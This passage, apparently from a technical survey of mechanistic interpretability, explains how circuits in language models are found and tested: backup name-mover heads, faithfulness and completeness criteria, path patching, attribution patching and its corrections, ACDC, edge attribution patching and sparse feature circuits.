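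The circuit contains no MLP layers, although the model can't do the task without them. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit's 26 heads therefore explain how information moves between positions but leave out much of the processing at each position.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads at once to check that they had not missed any others. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

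They then repeated the path patching experiment on the damaged model. Heads that had contributed only slightly to the right answer were now the main contributors. The negative name movers had become less harmful, and one, 10.7, now helped. The researchers picked out eight heads that belonged to no other class and whose direct effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they called arbitrary. Four of these backup name movers behaved much like the originals. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, one favored "John", and one attended to the second "John" and lowered its score.

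Methods that judge a component by removing it can underestimate its role when other components compensate. Removing the name mover heads has little effect on the answer because backup heads take over, although the name movers have the largest direct effect on the answer in the intact model. A search that patches one head at a time in the intact model can just as easily miss the backups.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy, caused this compensation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it on ordinary text across several model families and sizes. The compensation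 was incomplete on average but varied widely between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that "backup" components oppose the main signal all along, and that removing the signal releases this opposition rather than switching the components on. When they gradually weakened the signal, seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit responded in proportion, as their account predicts. The question isn't settled. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are there.

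### Three tests for a circuit

Because of the backup heads, Wang and colleagues needed to show more than that the circuit performed the task. They proposed three criteria, each of which involves knocking out heads by replacing their outputs with averages. F is the mean logit difference, M is the whole model, and C is the circuit, meaning the model with all other heads knocked out.

**Faithfulness** requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

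**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K). Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit that contains only one of them is faithful but incomplete. If a researcher removes that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails, but the model still produces the answer using the other mechanism.

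**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing the head along with K changes the circuit's performance compared with removing K alone.

The circuit passed the minimality test, but only narrowly for some heads. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in some setting, though for two of the backup heads the change was only from 0.45 to 0.41. The test counts changes in either direction. With the other two name movers already gone, removing head 9.6 raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and this increase counted as evidence for including the head.

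Completeness was harder to establish. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so the researchers sampled them in three ways. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave only small gaps between circuit and model. A greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time to maximize the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by the researchers' own criterion. The sets the search found mixed heads from several classes and did not indicate what was missing.

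A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit of 13 heads by leaving out the backup name movers, the negative name movers and a few less clear-cut heads. Its gap from the model was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but it failed the completeness test even with random subsets and whole classes of heads, which the full circuit passed. The full circuit's 13 extra heads helped explain what happens when heads are knocked out, but the faithfulness score did not reflect that improvement.

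The faithfulness score also depends on how the researcher removes the other heads. According to the companion post *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, Wang and colleagues at first replaced activations with averages over prompts from the task itself. These averages no longer identified the repeated name but still encoded that a name was repeated, so knocking out the duplicate token and induction heads seemed to have little effect. Averaging over prompts with three different names fixed this. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* later tested more variations, such as removing connections instead of whole heads, and reported scores above 100% and below 0% for the same circuit.

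Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, also retested it more strictly. He used causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, where the group had found the circuit. The method replaces everything that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from another input. The original faithfulness test allowed heads in the circuit to receive information from each other by any route. Variengien allowed only the connections in the published diagram, and the circuit kept 50% of the logit difference. When he also restricted the routes through the MLP layers, it kept 22%. Results varied widely between prompts. He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had believed from the 87% result, though not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. He guessed that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths, but that many other paths matter too.

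### Hypotheses about paths

Variengien tested the circuit as a claim about connections, which could be wrong even if the list of heads was right. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) based the method on such claims in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. Wang and colleagues had patched one connection at a time and looked for large effects. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first state a hypothesis that lists the paths from input to output that matter for a behaviour on a given set of inputs. They then feed a different input to all the other paths at once. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change.

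To do this, they need to alter one path without disturbing others that share its components. They use an operation called Treeify, which they illustrate with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, where each layer adds its output to a running sum:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Treeify gives each appearance its own copy:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

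When all four places hold the same input, the output is the same as before. But a researcher can now change x₃ alone to test the claim that f₁ doesn't use f₀'s output.

Suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, the clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 2. The clean output is (2 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 12. Setting only x₃ to 2 gives (4 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 28, so the claim is false. Ordinary patching of f₀ would also change x₁ and give 30, which combines the effect through f₁ with the effect that bypasses it.

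Few hypotheses about a real network hold exactly, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also measure how far each one falls short:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change when the "unimportant" paths get the other input ÷ average change when all paths do)

In the invented example, the corrupted output is 42. The hypothesis leaves a change of 16 out of a possible 30 unexplained, so it explains 47%. A hypothesis that lists every path scores 100% by definition, so a score is informative only alongside the number of paths the hypothesis lists.

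### Testing the account of induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this test to induction heads, for which Elhage and colleagues had already given a simple explanation. In the text "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", the model splits "Nathan" into the tokens "N" and "athan". A previous-token head records at "athan" that "N" came before it. At the second "N", an induction head attends to "athan" because of that record and copies it as the prediction.

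The researchers studied a model with two attention layers, eight heads in each and no MLP layers. Head 0.0 looked like a previous token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 looked like induction heads. They turned the simple explanation into three claims about what the induction heads use:

- The query depends only on the current token.
- The key depends only on the output of the previous token head.
- The value depends only on the token to copy.

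The researchers measured the change in the model's loss on each token of ordinary web text. A score of 0% meant doing no better than a hypothesis in which the induction heads don't matter. The claims scored 48.7%, 53.3% and 64.1% when tested separately, but only 28.2% when tested together. The standard account was partly right, but it failed as a full description of what these two heads do.

The first refinement came from examining attention patterns. Several first-layer heads attend mostly to their own position, where they transform the current token, and the induction heads could also be using the transformed token. Adding these paths raised the score to 72.6% for the query and 86.2% for the value. The key's score barely improved, and the combined hypothesis explained 48.6%.

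The key was still poor, so the researchers suspected that the heads match more than one token. If "A1 A2 B" appeared earlier, a head might predict B only after "A1 A2" appears again. Letting the queries and keys use the last three tokens raised the total to 55.2%.

For the last refinement, they looked at individual words on which the patched model did worse than the original. These were often names that had appeared earlier in the text, such as "Newport". They proposed that head 1.5 also does something simpler than induction, which they called parroting. It raises the probability of certain tokens just because they have already occurred. Allowing for this raised the share of the effect explained to 73.5%, which left about a quarter unexplained in a model far smaller than GPT-2 small.

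These percentages depend heavily on the metric. An earlier post from Redwood Research, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tested similar hypotheses on a model of the same design. The simple account explained 35% in that test, and successive refinements reached 62%, 76% and 91%. But the post measured average loss, so a patch that worsened some predictions and improved others could appear to change nothing, and it counted only tokens after which induction tends to be useful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues counted every change in either direction, which is a harder test.

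### What a passing score leaves open

A high score shows that the listed paths are sufficient, but other paths may also contribute. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components. Any set that contains a majority explains 100% of the behaviour, even though the remaining components also contribute to the vote. The completeness criterion used for the indirect object circuit was meant to detect such omissions, but path patching does not detect them. A false hypothesis can also pass if the sample leaves out the rare inputs on which it fails badly.

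The choice of corrupted input matters here as much as it did in causal tracing. In one experiment, GPT-2 small completed the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N was a number. Without patching, it continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Patching in head 5.6's output for a noised N reduced this to 82.5%, while patching in its output for a different number left it at 88.0%. The researchers suggested that this head helps to recognize that N is a number, information that noise destroys but a different number preserves. A hypothesis that leaves the head out can therefore pass the test that uses a different number but fail the one that uses noise.

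Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found most of their refinements by manually inspecting attention patterns and errors, which was laborious. As an easier alternative, they ranked heads by their individual effects and added them to the hypothesis in that order. On the number prompts, two of GPT-2 small's 144 heads explained 72.8% and eight explained 98.0%. Such a ranking works less well where heads can replace one another, because a backup head's individual effect may be small until the head it replaces is removed.

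## Attribution patching as a cheap approximation

Ranking components by their individual effects, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did, takes one run of the model per component. This is quick for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but impractical for small components in large models. In *AtP*, a Google DeepMind paper, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) consider Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. On a 1,024-token prompt, it has 2.7 billion neuron activations, counting each neuron once per token. Exact patching would need 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts, and researchers usually want an average over many pairs. Patching connections would take even more runs, because their number grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

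Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) describes a way to estimate the effects of all these activation patches at once, based on a project at Anthropic in early 2022. The method approximates the model as linear near the run being patched.

### The first-order estimate

Take one site in the corrupted run and treat the metric m as a function of the activation there, with the prompt held fixed. Denoising changes that activation from its corrupted value to its clean one. The gradient of m lists how fast the metric changes as each number in the activation changes. If the patch is small, the metric stays close to a straight line with that slope:

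m(clean) − m(corrupted) ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient of m at the corrupted run

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. The calculation takes three passes through the model:

1. Run the clean prompt forward and store its activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt forward and store its activations.
3. Run backward from the metric through the corrupted run. Backpropagation, the algorithm that developers use to train networks, yields the gradient for every activation in one sweep.

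Each site then needs only a subtraction and a multiplication. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, however many sites there are. Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, so Nanda estimated the speedup at about 30,000 times. For noising, the researcher takes the gradient in the clean run instead.

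The estimate can fail, for example, when the metric is ReLU(a − 1) and the activation a is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

- **Exact effect:** ReLU(3 − 1) − ReLU(0 − 1) = 2 − 0 = 2.
- **Gradient at a = 0:** 0, because the function is flat below a = 1.
- **Estimate:** (3 − 0) × 0 = 0.

The estimate misses the component completely. In the noising direction, the gradient at a = 3 is 1, so the estimate is −3, while the exact effect is −2. Overestimates like this do less harm than misses. Nanda suggested using attribution patching to draw up a shortlist and then patching the top candidates exactly, which reveals any that don't matter but leaves out components whose estimates were too low to make the shortlist.

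### Saturation and cancellation

Attention heads can produce the same kind of failure as the ReLU example. A head converts its attention scores into weights with softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1. If the other scores stay fixed, the weight on one position follows an S-shaped curve as its score rises. The curve is nearly flat, or saturated, when the weight is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a position's score is 8 below its only rival's in the corrupted run and 2 above it in the clean run. Its weight rises from 0.0003 to 0.88, but extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives a rise of only 0.003.

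Attribution patching can also be inaccurate when a component raises the metric directly but lowers it through later layers, because the two effects partly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which makes the component look ten times less important than it is.

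*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) showed that effects can also cancel inside softmax. Consider a head that gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, where the values at those positions are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. Removing either of the first two scores shifts all the weight to the other, so the output stays 1. The gradient for each score is zero, although the output depends entirely on these two positions. Exact patching of a single score would also find no effect, so the approximation doesn't cause this failure. Both methods miss the positions because they consider one score at a time. Edin and colleagues therefore modified the gradients to approximate the effect of removing several scores together.

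Attribution patching can overestimate an effect when an attention head's queries and keys both depend on the same earlier value, because the head multiplies them together. In one example, the product is 180, and setting the earlier value to zero removes all of it. The gradient-based estimate is 360 because it counts the change once through the query and again through the key.

### Agreement with exact patching

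Nanda compared attribution patching with exact activation patching on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for individual heads, including their queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers, except the first MLP layer. The attribution patching estimates were enough to recover the broad outline of the circuit Wang and colleagues had found.

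The estimates were poor for the first MLP layer and for the residual stream as a whole. Nanda attributed the first failure to the layer's role in GPT-2 small, where it acts much like a second embedding, turning each token into a vector. The vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, and there is no reason to expect the model to behave smoothly between one token's vector and another's.

Attribution patching works poorly on the residual stream mainly because of layer normalization, which rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. Rescaling undoes any change that only makes the stream longer or shorter, so the gradient-based estimate omits the part of a patch that points along the current stream. This causes large errors when the patch replaces the whole stream, but matters little for one head's output, which is usually a small part of the stream and points in a different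 direction. Normalization made the estimates inaccurate even close to the last layer, where Nanda had expected them to be nearly perfect because little computation remains.

Later comparisons were less favourable. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on the same task. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between attribution patching and exact patching was 0.006. One badly misjudged layer can sharply lower a correlation, so some of the estimates may still have been useful, but agreement in GPT-2 small doesn't guarantee agreement in larger GPT-2 models. For connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found only a weak relationship between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice as large.

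Rezaei Jafari and colleagues raised the GPT-2 Large correlation to 0.956 by replacing the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that uses fixed rules to trace a network's output back to its inputs. Some of these rules treat attention weights and normalization factors as constants. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Researchers also have to choose suitable rules for each type of model.

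### Finding the missed components

Kramár and colleagues focused on the components that attribution patching misses. They used noising and developed a fix for each of two causes of these misses, saturation and cancellation.

Their fix for saturation recomputes the attention weights exactly after each patch to a query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the invented example, this replaces the predicted change of 0.003 with the true change of 0.88. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

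Their fix for cancellation, GradDrop, runs an extra backward pass for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example above, blocking the layer that carries the −0.99 leaves an estimate of 1.00, so the component no longer looks negligible. In one test, GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of three important neurons. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected from cancellation, but the third had no direct effect.

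The researchers named the version of attribution patching with both fixes AtP* and tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using single prompt pairs as well as larger sets. For each method, they counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest effects and confirm them by exact patching. The alternatives included patching components one at a time in arbitrary order, patching random subsets, and patching blocks of components before searching the most promising blocks. Attribution patching needed fewer forward passes than any of these, and AtP* found important components that the plain version had ranked too low.

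Attribution patching was only somewhat less efficient when the two prompts were snippets of unrelated text, so its success did not depend on carefully matched prompts. GradDrop helped less on large sets of prompts, because cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt. For such sets, Kramár and colleagues recommended the saturation fix alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They suggested that exact patching may be better for whole layers. Their tests evaluated rankings, so they did not show how close the estimated effects came to the true ones.

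AtP* can still miss components, so the paper that introduced it adds a check. The researcher sets aside the top-ranked components (1,024 in the paper's example) and patches random subsets of the rest, then compares, for each remaining component, the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect the ranking could have missed. The check doesn't use gradients, but it assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up, so strong interactions between components can bias it.

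### Second-order corrections

The fixes in AtP* deal with two particular causes of error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, used a more general correction for curvature, meaning the change in the gradient as the activation changes. With δ for the difference between the two activations, the exact effect is:

exact effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. If the metric is a² and a goes from 1 to 3, the exact effect is 8. The gradient term gives 2 × 2 = 4 and the second term gives ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which add up to 8. Computing all of H would take a lot of compute, but computing Hδ takes only an extra backward pass.

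The correction doesn't change the estimate in the ReLU example, because the curvature at a = 0 is also zero. Zhang and Wang also proposed a version that splits the patch into smaller steps and recalculates the slope and curvature at each one. With five steps, the estimate in the ReLU example is 1.8, close to the true value of 2.

Most of the curvature came from the network after the patched component. In the MLP neurons examined, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

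They measured the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a share of the range of exact effects. These are some of their results for attention heads:

| Model and task | First-order | Second-order | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
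| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

For Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On the factual prompts, where the corruption replaced one token with a random one, neither version helped much. In GPT-2 small, plain attribution patching already recovered 95% of the 20 most important heads on the indirect object task, and the second-order correction raised this to 100%. The ranks of individual heads could still change a lot. Head 4.11, for example, ranked 7th by exact patching, 27th by the first-order estimate and 12th after correction. On the task of completing a date range with a later year, the five-step version raised the overlap with the true top five heads in the same model from 70.1% to 83.2%.

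Zhang and Wang suggested correcting only the estimates that look unreliable. They scored reliability by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. In GPT-2 small, correcting only the flagged heads achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28% of the compute.

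The practical case for this procedure is weak. The second-order term must be calculated separately for each head, because a single calculation for all of them would mix in the interactions between heads. Zhang and Wang count one forward and two backward passes per head, whereas patching the head exactly takes one forward pass and has no approximation error. The reliability score also requires the second-order calculation. The work is more useful for diagnosing where the errors come from than for saving computation.

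Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the computation for exact patches instead. They noticed that many components' errors on a given prompt have the same sign, so they patch a small sample of neurons exactly, take the median error, and shift the estimates for all the unmeasured neurons by that amount. They use the remaining computation for exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates.

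With 256 exact patches per layer, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with spending the same time only on the largest estimates. In Gemma, both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the lower error mainly helps researchers who need to know the sizes of the effects.

Zhang and colleagues also tried applying corrections learned on one set of prompts to another. For attention heads on factual prompts, this cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79%. On the indirect object task, it increased the error by 52% in one of the two models, so corrections learned on some prompts can make the estimates worse on others.

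### Linearity and the return of gradients

Unlike exact patching, attribution patching assumes that the metric changes in proportion to the patch. Its users accept this assumption because it saves computation. Nanda called "assume everything is linear" an extremely convenient assumption, asked whether it was remotely principled, and answered "maybe". Researchers can use the method without believing that networks are nearly linear, as long as they follow it with exact patching, so its popularity is weak evidence of what they believe about how networks compute.

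The linear approximation can still bias a search that starts with attribution patching towards components whose effects are roughly linear and independent of other components. A component that works through saturated attention, or only in combination with others, tends to get a low estimate and may never reach the exact test. The curvature that makes these estimates inaccurate can also make one component's effect depend on another's.

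Attribution patching also brought back a family of methods that mechanistic interpretability researchers had distanced themselves from. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the field's name to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which typically use gradients to highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification. Saliency methods dominated interpretability research on image classifiers at the time but faced growing criticism. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the work of Nanda and of Kramár and colleagues as evidence that researchers in the field have since abandoned this distinction.

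Attribution patching closely resembles a saliency method that multiplies each input value by its gradient. Apart from the sign, this is the attribution patching formula for replacing the input with zero. Kramár and colleagues point out that engineers had used similar formulas since 2016 to decide which parts of a network to prune. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which dates from 2015, comes from the same older tradition, and Nanda co-authored the 2025 paper that adapted it to patching. Attribution patching added a specific intervention whose effect the gradient is used to predict. Researchers can carry out that intervention and measure the error, which is how they discovered the failures with saturated attention and the residual stream.

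## Automated circuit discovery

After scoring individual components, researchers still have to decide which components and connections to keep in the circuit. Wang and colleagues did this by hand for the indirect object task, through a series of path patching experiments. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noted that several groups had followed much the same workflow. Each group chose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it and a metric, and decided how finely to divide the model, for example into heads and MLP layers or into neurons. They then patched repeatedly and removed everything the behaviour didn't seem to need. Conmy and colleagues automated the repeated patching with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC).

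### The ACDC algorithm

ACDC represents the model as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. Every layer reads the whole residual stream, so nearly every component has an edge to all the components after it. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges when each head's query, key and value inputs count separately.

The researcher sets a threshold, τ, and the algorithm does the rest:

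1. Run the corrupted prompts and store the activations. Start with the full graph as the current circuit.
2. Go to the output node and pick one of the edges that enter it.
3. Run the clean prompts with the corrupted value on that edge and on all the edges deleted so far.
4. If the match between the circuit's predictions and the full model's worsens by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.
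5. Repeat for the node's other edges, then move back through the graph, node by node, to the input.

Conmy and colleagues usually measured how closely a circuit matched the model by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the current circuit's divergence from the model is 0.20. If patching an edge raises this to 0.22, ACDC deletes the edge because the increase is less than τ, then measures the next edge's increase from 0.22. The threshold therefore limits the increase from each deletion but not the total, which can become large over thousands of deletions.

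ACDC keeps earlier deletions in place as it tests later edges, so it can detect some components that patching one edge at a time in the intact model would miss. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which two heads, x and y, both output 1 and an MLP computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). The result is 1 if either head is active, so setting one head to zero changes nothing, and testing each head separately would find neither. ACDC deletes the first head it tests, which makes the second essential, so it keeps the second. The order of testing therefore determines which head ends up in the circuit. Order also mattered in a real two-layer model with induction heads, where testing each layer's heads in increasing numerical order gave better circuits.

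### Recovering two manual circuits

Other researchers had already traced a circuit by hand for the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes a date range with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which were among the 262 in the manual circuit and which together covered all five of its component types.

For the indirect object task, Conmy and colleagues used 50 sentences from a single template. With τ at 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads, which were enough to perform the task and were all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found manually. This run used a coarser graph that did not separate queries, keys and values, and it took eight minutes on one GPU. The nine heads did not include the negative name movers, which lower the score of the right answer. With τ at 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges and found the negative name movers, along with several heads that the manual study had not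 reported.

The manual circuit for this task has 1,041 edges, but that number depends partly on how the circuit was built for the comparison. Wang and colleagues had described classes of heads, so Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the next and added the MLP layers. They made similar choices for Greater-Than. An edge in the manual circuit that ACDC left out may never have mattered, and Conmy and colleagues warned that their reference circuits were not fully reliable.

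To compare settings without picking one threshold, they ran ACDC at many thresholds and plotted the share of edges in the manually identified circuits that it found against the share of other edges it wrongly kept. The area under this curve is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for random guessing. The task metrics were the logit difference for indirect object identification and, for Greater-Than, the total probability of later years minus the total probability of earlier years.

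| Replacement value | Metric | Indirect object | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.853 |
| Corrupted prompt | Task metric | 0.589 | 0.461 |
| Zero | KL divergence | 0.539 | 0.701 |
| Zero | Task metric | 0.447 | 0.491 |

The researchers joined the points on each curve pessimistically, which lowers the areas somewhat. Even allowing for this, the task metric scored only 0.461 across thresholds on Greater-Than, yet the run that recovered 68 correct edges used it. Someone without a manual circuit to compare against would have had little reason to choose that metric and threshold.

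The best settings also varied between models. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so they knew the correct circuits. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but scored 0.679 and 0.200 when it used corrupted activations, the opposite of the pattern in GPT-2 small.

When ACDC used the logit difference as its metric, it found no negative name movers at any threshold. Deleting one of these heads raises the logit difference, which the algorithm counts as an improvement. Some of the resulting circuits had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. The KL divergence avoids this problem because it penalizes any departure from the model's predictions, including higher confidence in the right answer.

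### Edge attribution patching

ACDC runs the model once for every edge. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy replaced those runs with the gradient approximation. They score the edge from a sender to a receiver as follows:

edge score = (sender's corrupted output − sender's clean output) · gradient of the metric at the receiver's input

The receiver's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so a single gradient can be used to score every edge that enters it, and attribution patching can score the whole graph in three passes. In GPT-2 small, these replace about 32,000 forward passes per pair of prompts. The gap widens quickly as models grow, because ACDC tests each edge separately and its compute therefore grows roughly quadratically with the number of components, although the paper describes the growth as exponential.

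After scoring the edges, the researchers kept the k edges with the largest absolute scores. They called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). On three tasks with manual circuits, EAP had the largest area under the curve on two, and ACDC with the KL divergence had the largest on the third. This was surprising because the estimates agreed only weakly with exact patching, but a rough ranking was evidently enough to recover much of a manual circuit. The researchers also suggested running ACDC on the smaller graph that EAP leaves. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the combination did better than EAP alone.

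EAP cannot use the KL divergence as its metric. In the clean run, the model's divergence from its own predictions is zero, its minimum, so every gradient is also zero. Users have to choose a task metric instead.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with integrated gradients, an older technique for attributing a prediction to parts of the input. They blended the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, computed the gradient for each blend and used the average gradient in the edge score. In the earlier ReLU example, attribution patching estimated an effect of 0 when the true effect was 2. Averaging the gradient over five evenly spaced points gives an estimate of 2.4, assuming that the activation changes linearly with the blending proportion.

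Hanna and colleagues used five blends, so their method, EAP-IG, takes about five times as long as EAP. A simpler alternative averages the gradients from just the clean and corrupted runs, and EAP-IG beat it on only one of their six tasks.

Keeping the top k edges can leave components with no connection to the output, so they also introduced a greedy search that starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit built so far.

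### Overlap and faithfulness

ACDC and EAP were both well regarded mainly because the circuits they found overlapped with circuits found by hand. Hanna and colleagues instead measured faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour remains when every edge outside the circuit is given corrupted values. A score of 1 means all of the behaviour remains, and 0 means no more remains than in the corrupted run.

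High overlap with a manual circuit does not guarantee faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the manual indirect object circuit had a faithfulness of 0. For Greater-Than, the equivalent circuit had a faithfulness of 0.51.

Overlap counts every component or edge equally, but a single missing edge can disable a circuit. A circuit may contain every component in a chain and still fail if nothing connects the chain to the clean prompt. In GPT-2 small, much of the information from the prompt passes through the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer. EAP scored this edge too low on subject-verb agreement, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG ranked the edge highly and avoided this failure.

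EAP-IG matched or beat EAP in faithfulness on all six tasks. Its scores correlated better with exact patching overall, but its complete ranking of edges matched exact patching less well than EAP's did. It improved the estimates for the top 50 or so edges, where errors matter most. On the indirect object task, with the logit difference as the metric, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while exact patching soon produced circuits above 0.8.

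Overlap between the circuits for two tasks can also mislead. One circuit named the country of a capital city, and another named the category of an object (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems"). Their node overlap, the number of components they shared divided by the number of distinct components across both, was 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task, probably because the category circuit was much larger.

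### From judgements to default settings

Wang and colleagues used judgement throughout their search, for example to group heads by role, decide which path to patch next and choose combinations of heads to remove. ACDC and EAP need none of this judgement. Any user with the same prompts and settings gets the same circuit, and a search that once took months of expert work can take minutes.

Automated methods output a graph but do not yet interpret its nodes. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies the same task in a non-transformer language model, identifies this as their main weakness. A researcher can add the interpretation afterwards. One group used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The circuit included an MLP layer at the word "is", although that word carries no information about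 gender on its own. The group then checked the attention patterns by hand and confirmed that later heads attended to "is".

In the model that completes Python documentation, the manual study had found one head performing two functions at two token positions. To save time, Conmy and colleagues used a default setting that did not separate positions in the graph, so ACDC could recover the head but could not distinguish its two functions.

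Automation also narrowed the search over combinations of edges. ACDC tests only the combinations that arise from the order in which it deletes edges. EAP scores each edge once, with the rest of the model intact, then ranks the edges and applies a single cut-off. Backup heads can therefore get low scores and be dropped, and no later step tests them again.

### Learned features instead of heads

Choosing heads and MLP layers as the units also limits what a circuit can explain, because each can serve several purposes. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, kept the gradient-based search but changed the units. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

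activation = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + constant + error

Each v is a learned direction, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Most f values are zero on any given input. The error term makes the equation exact, so researchers can insert this decomposition into the model without changing its output and then patch features as if they were components. In Pythia-70M, the small model that Marks and colleagues studied, the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in activations, so they included the errors as nodes too.

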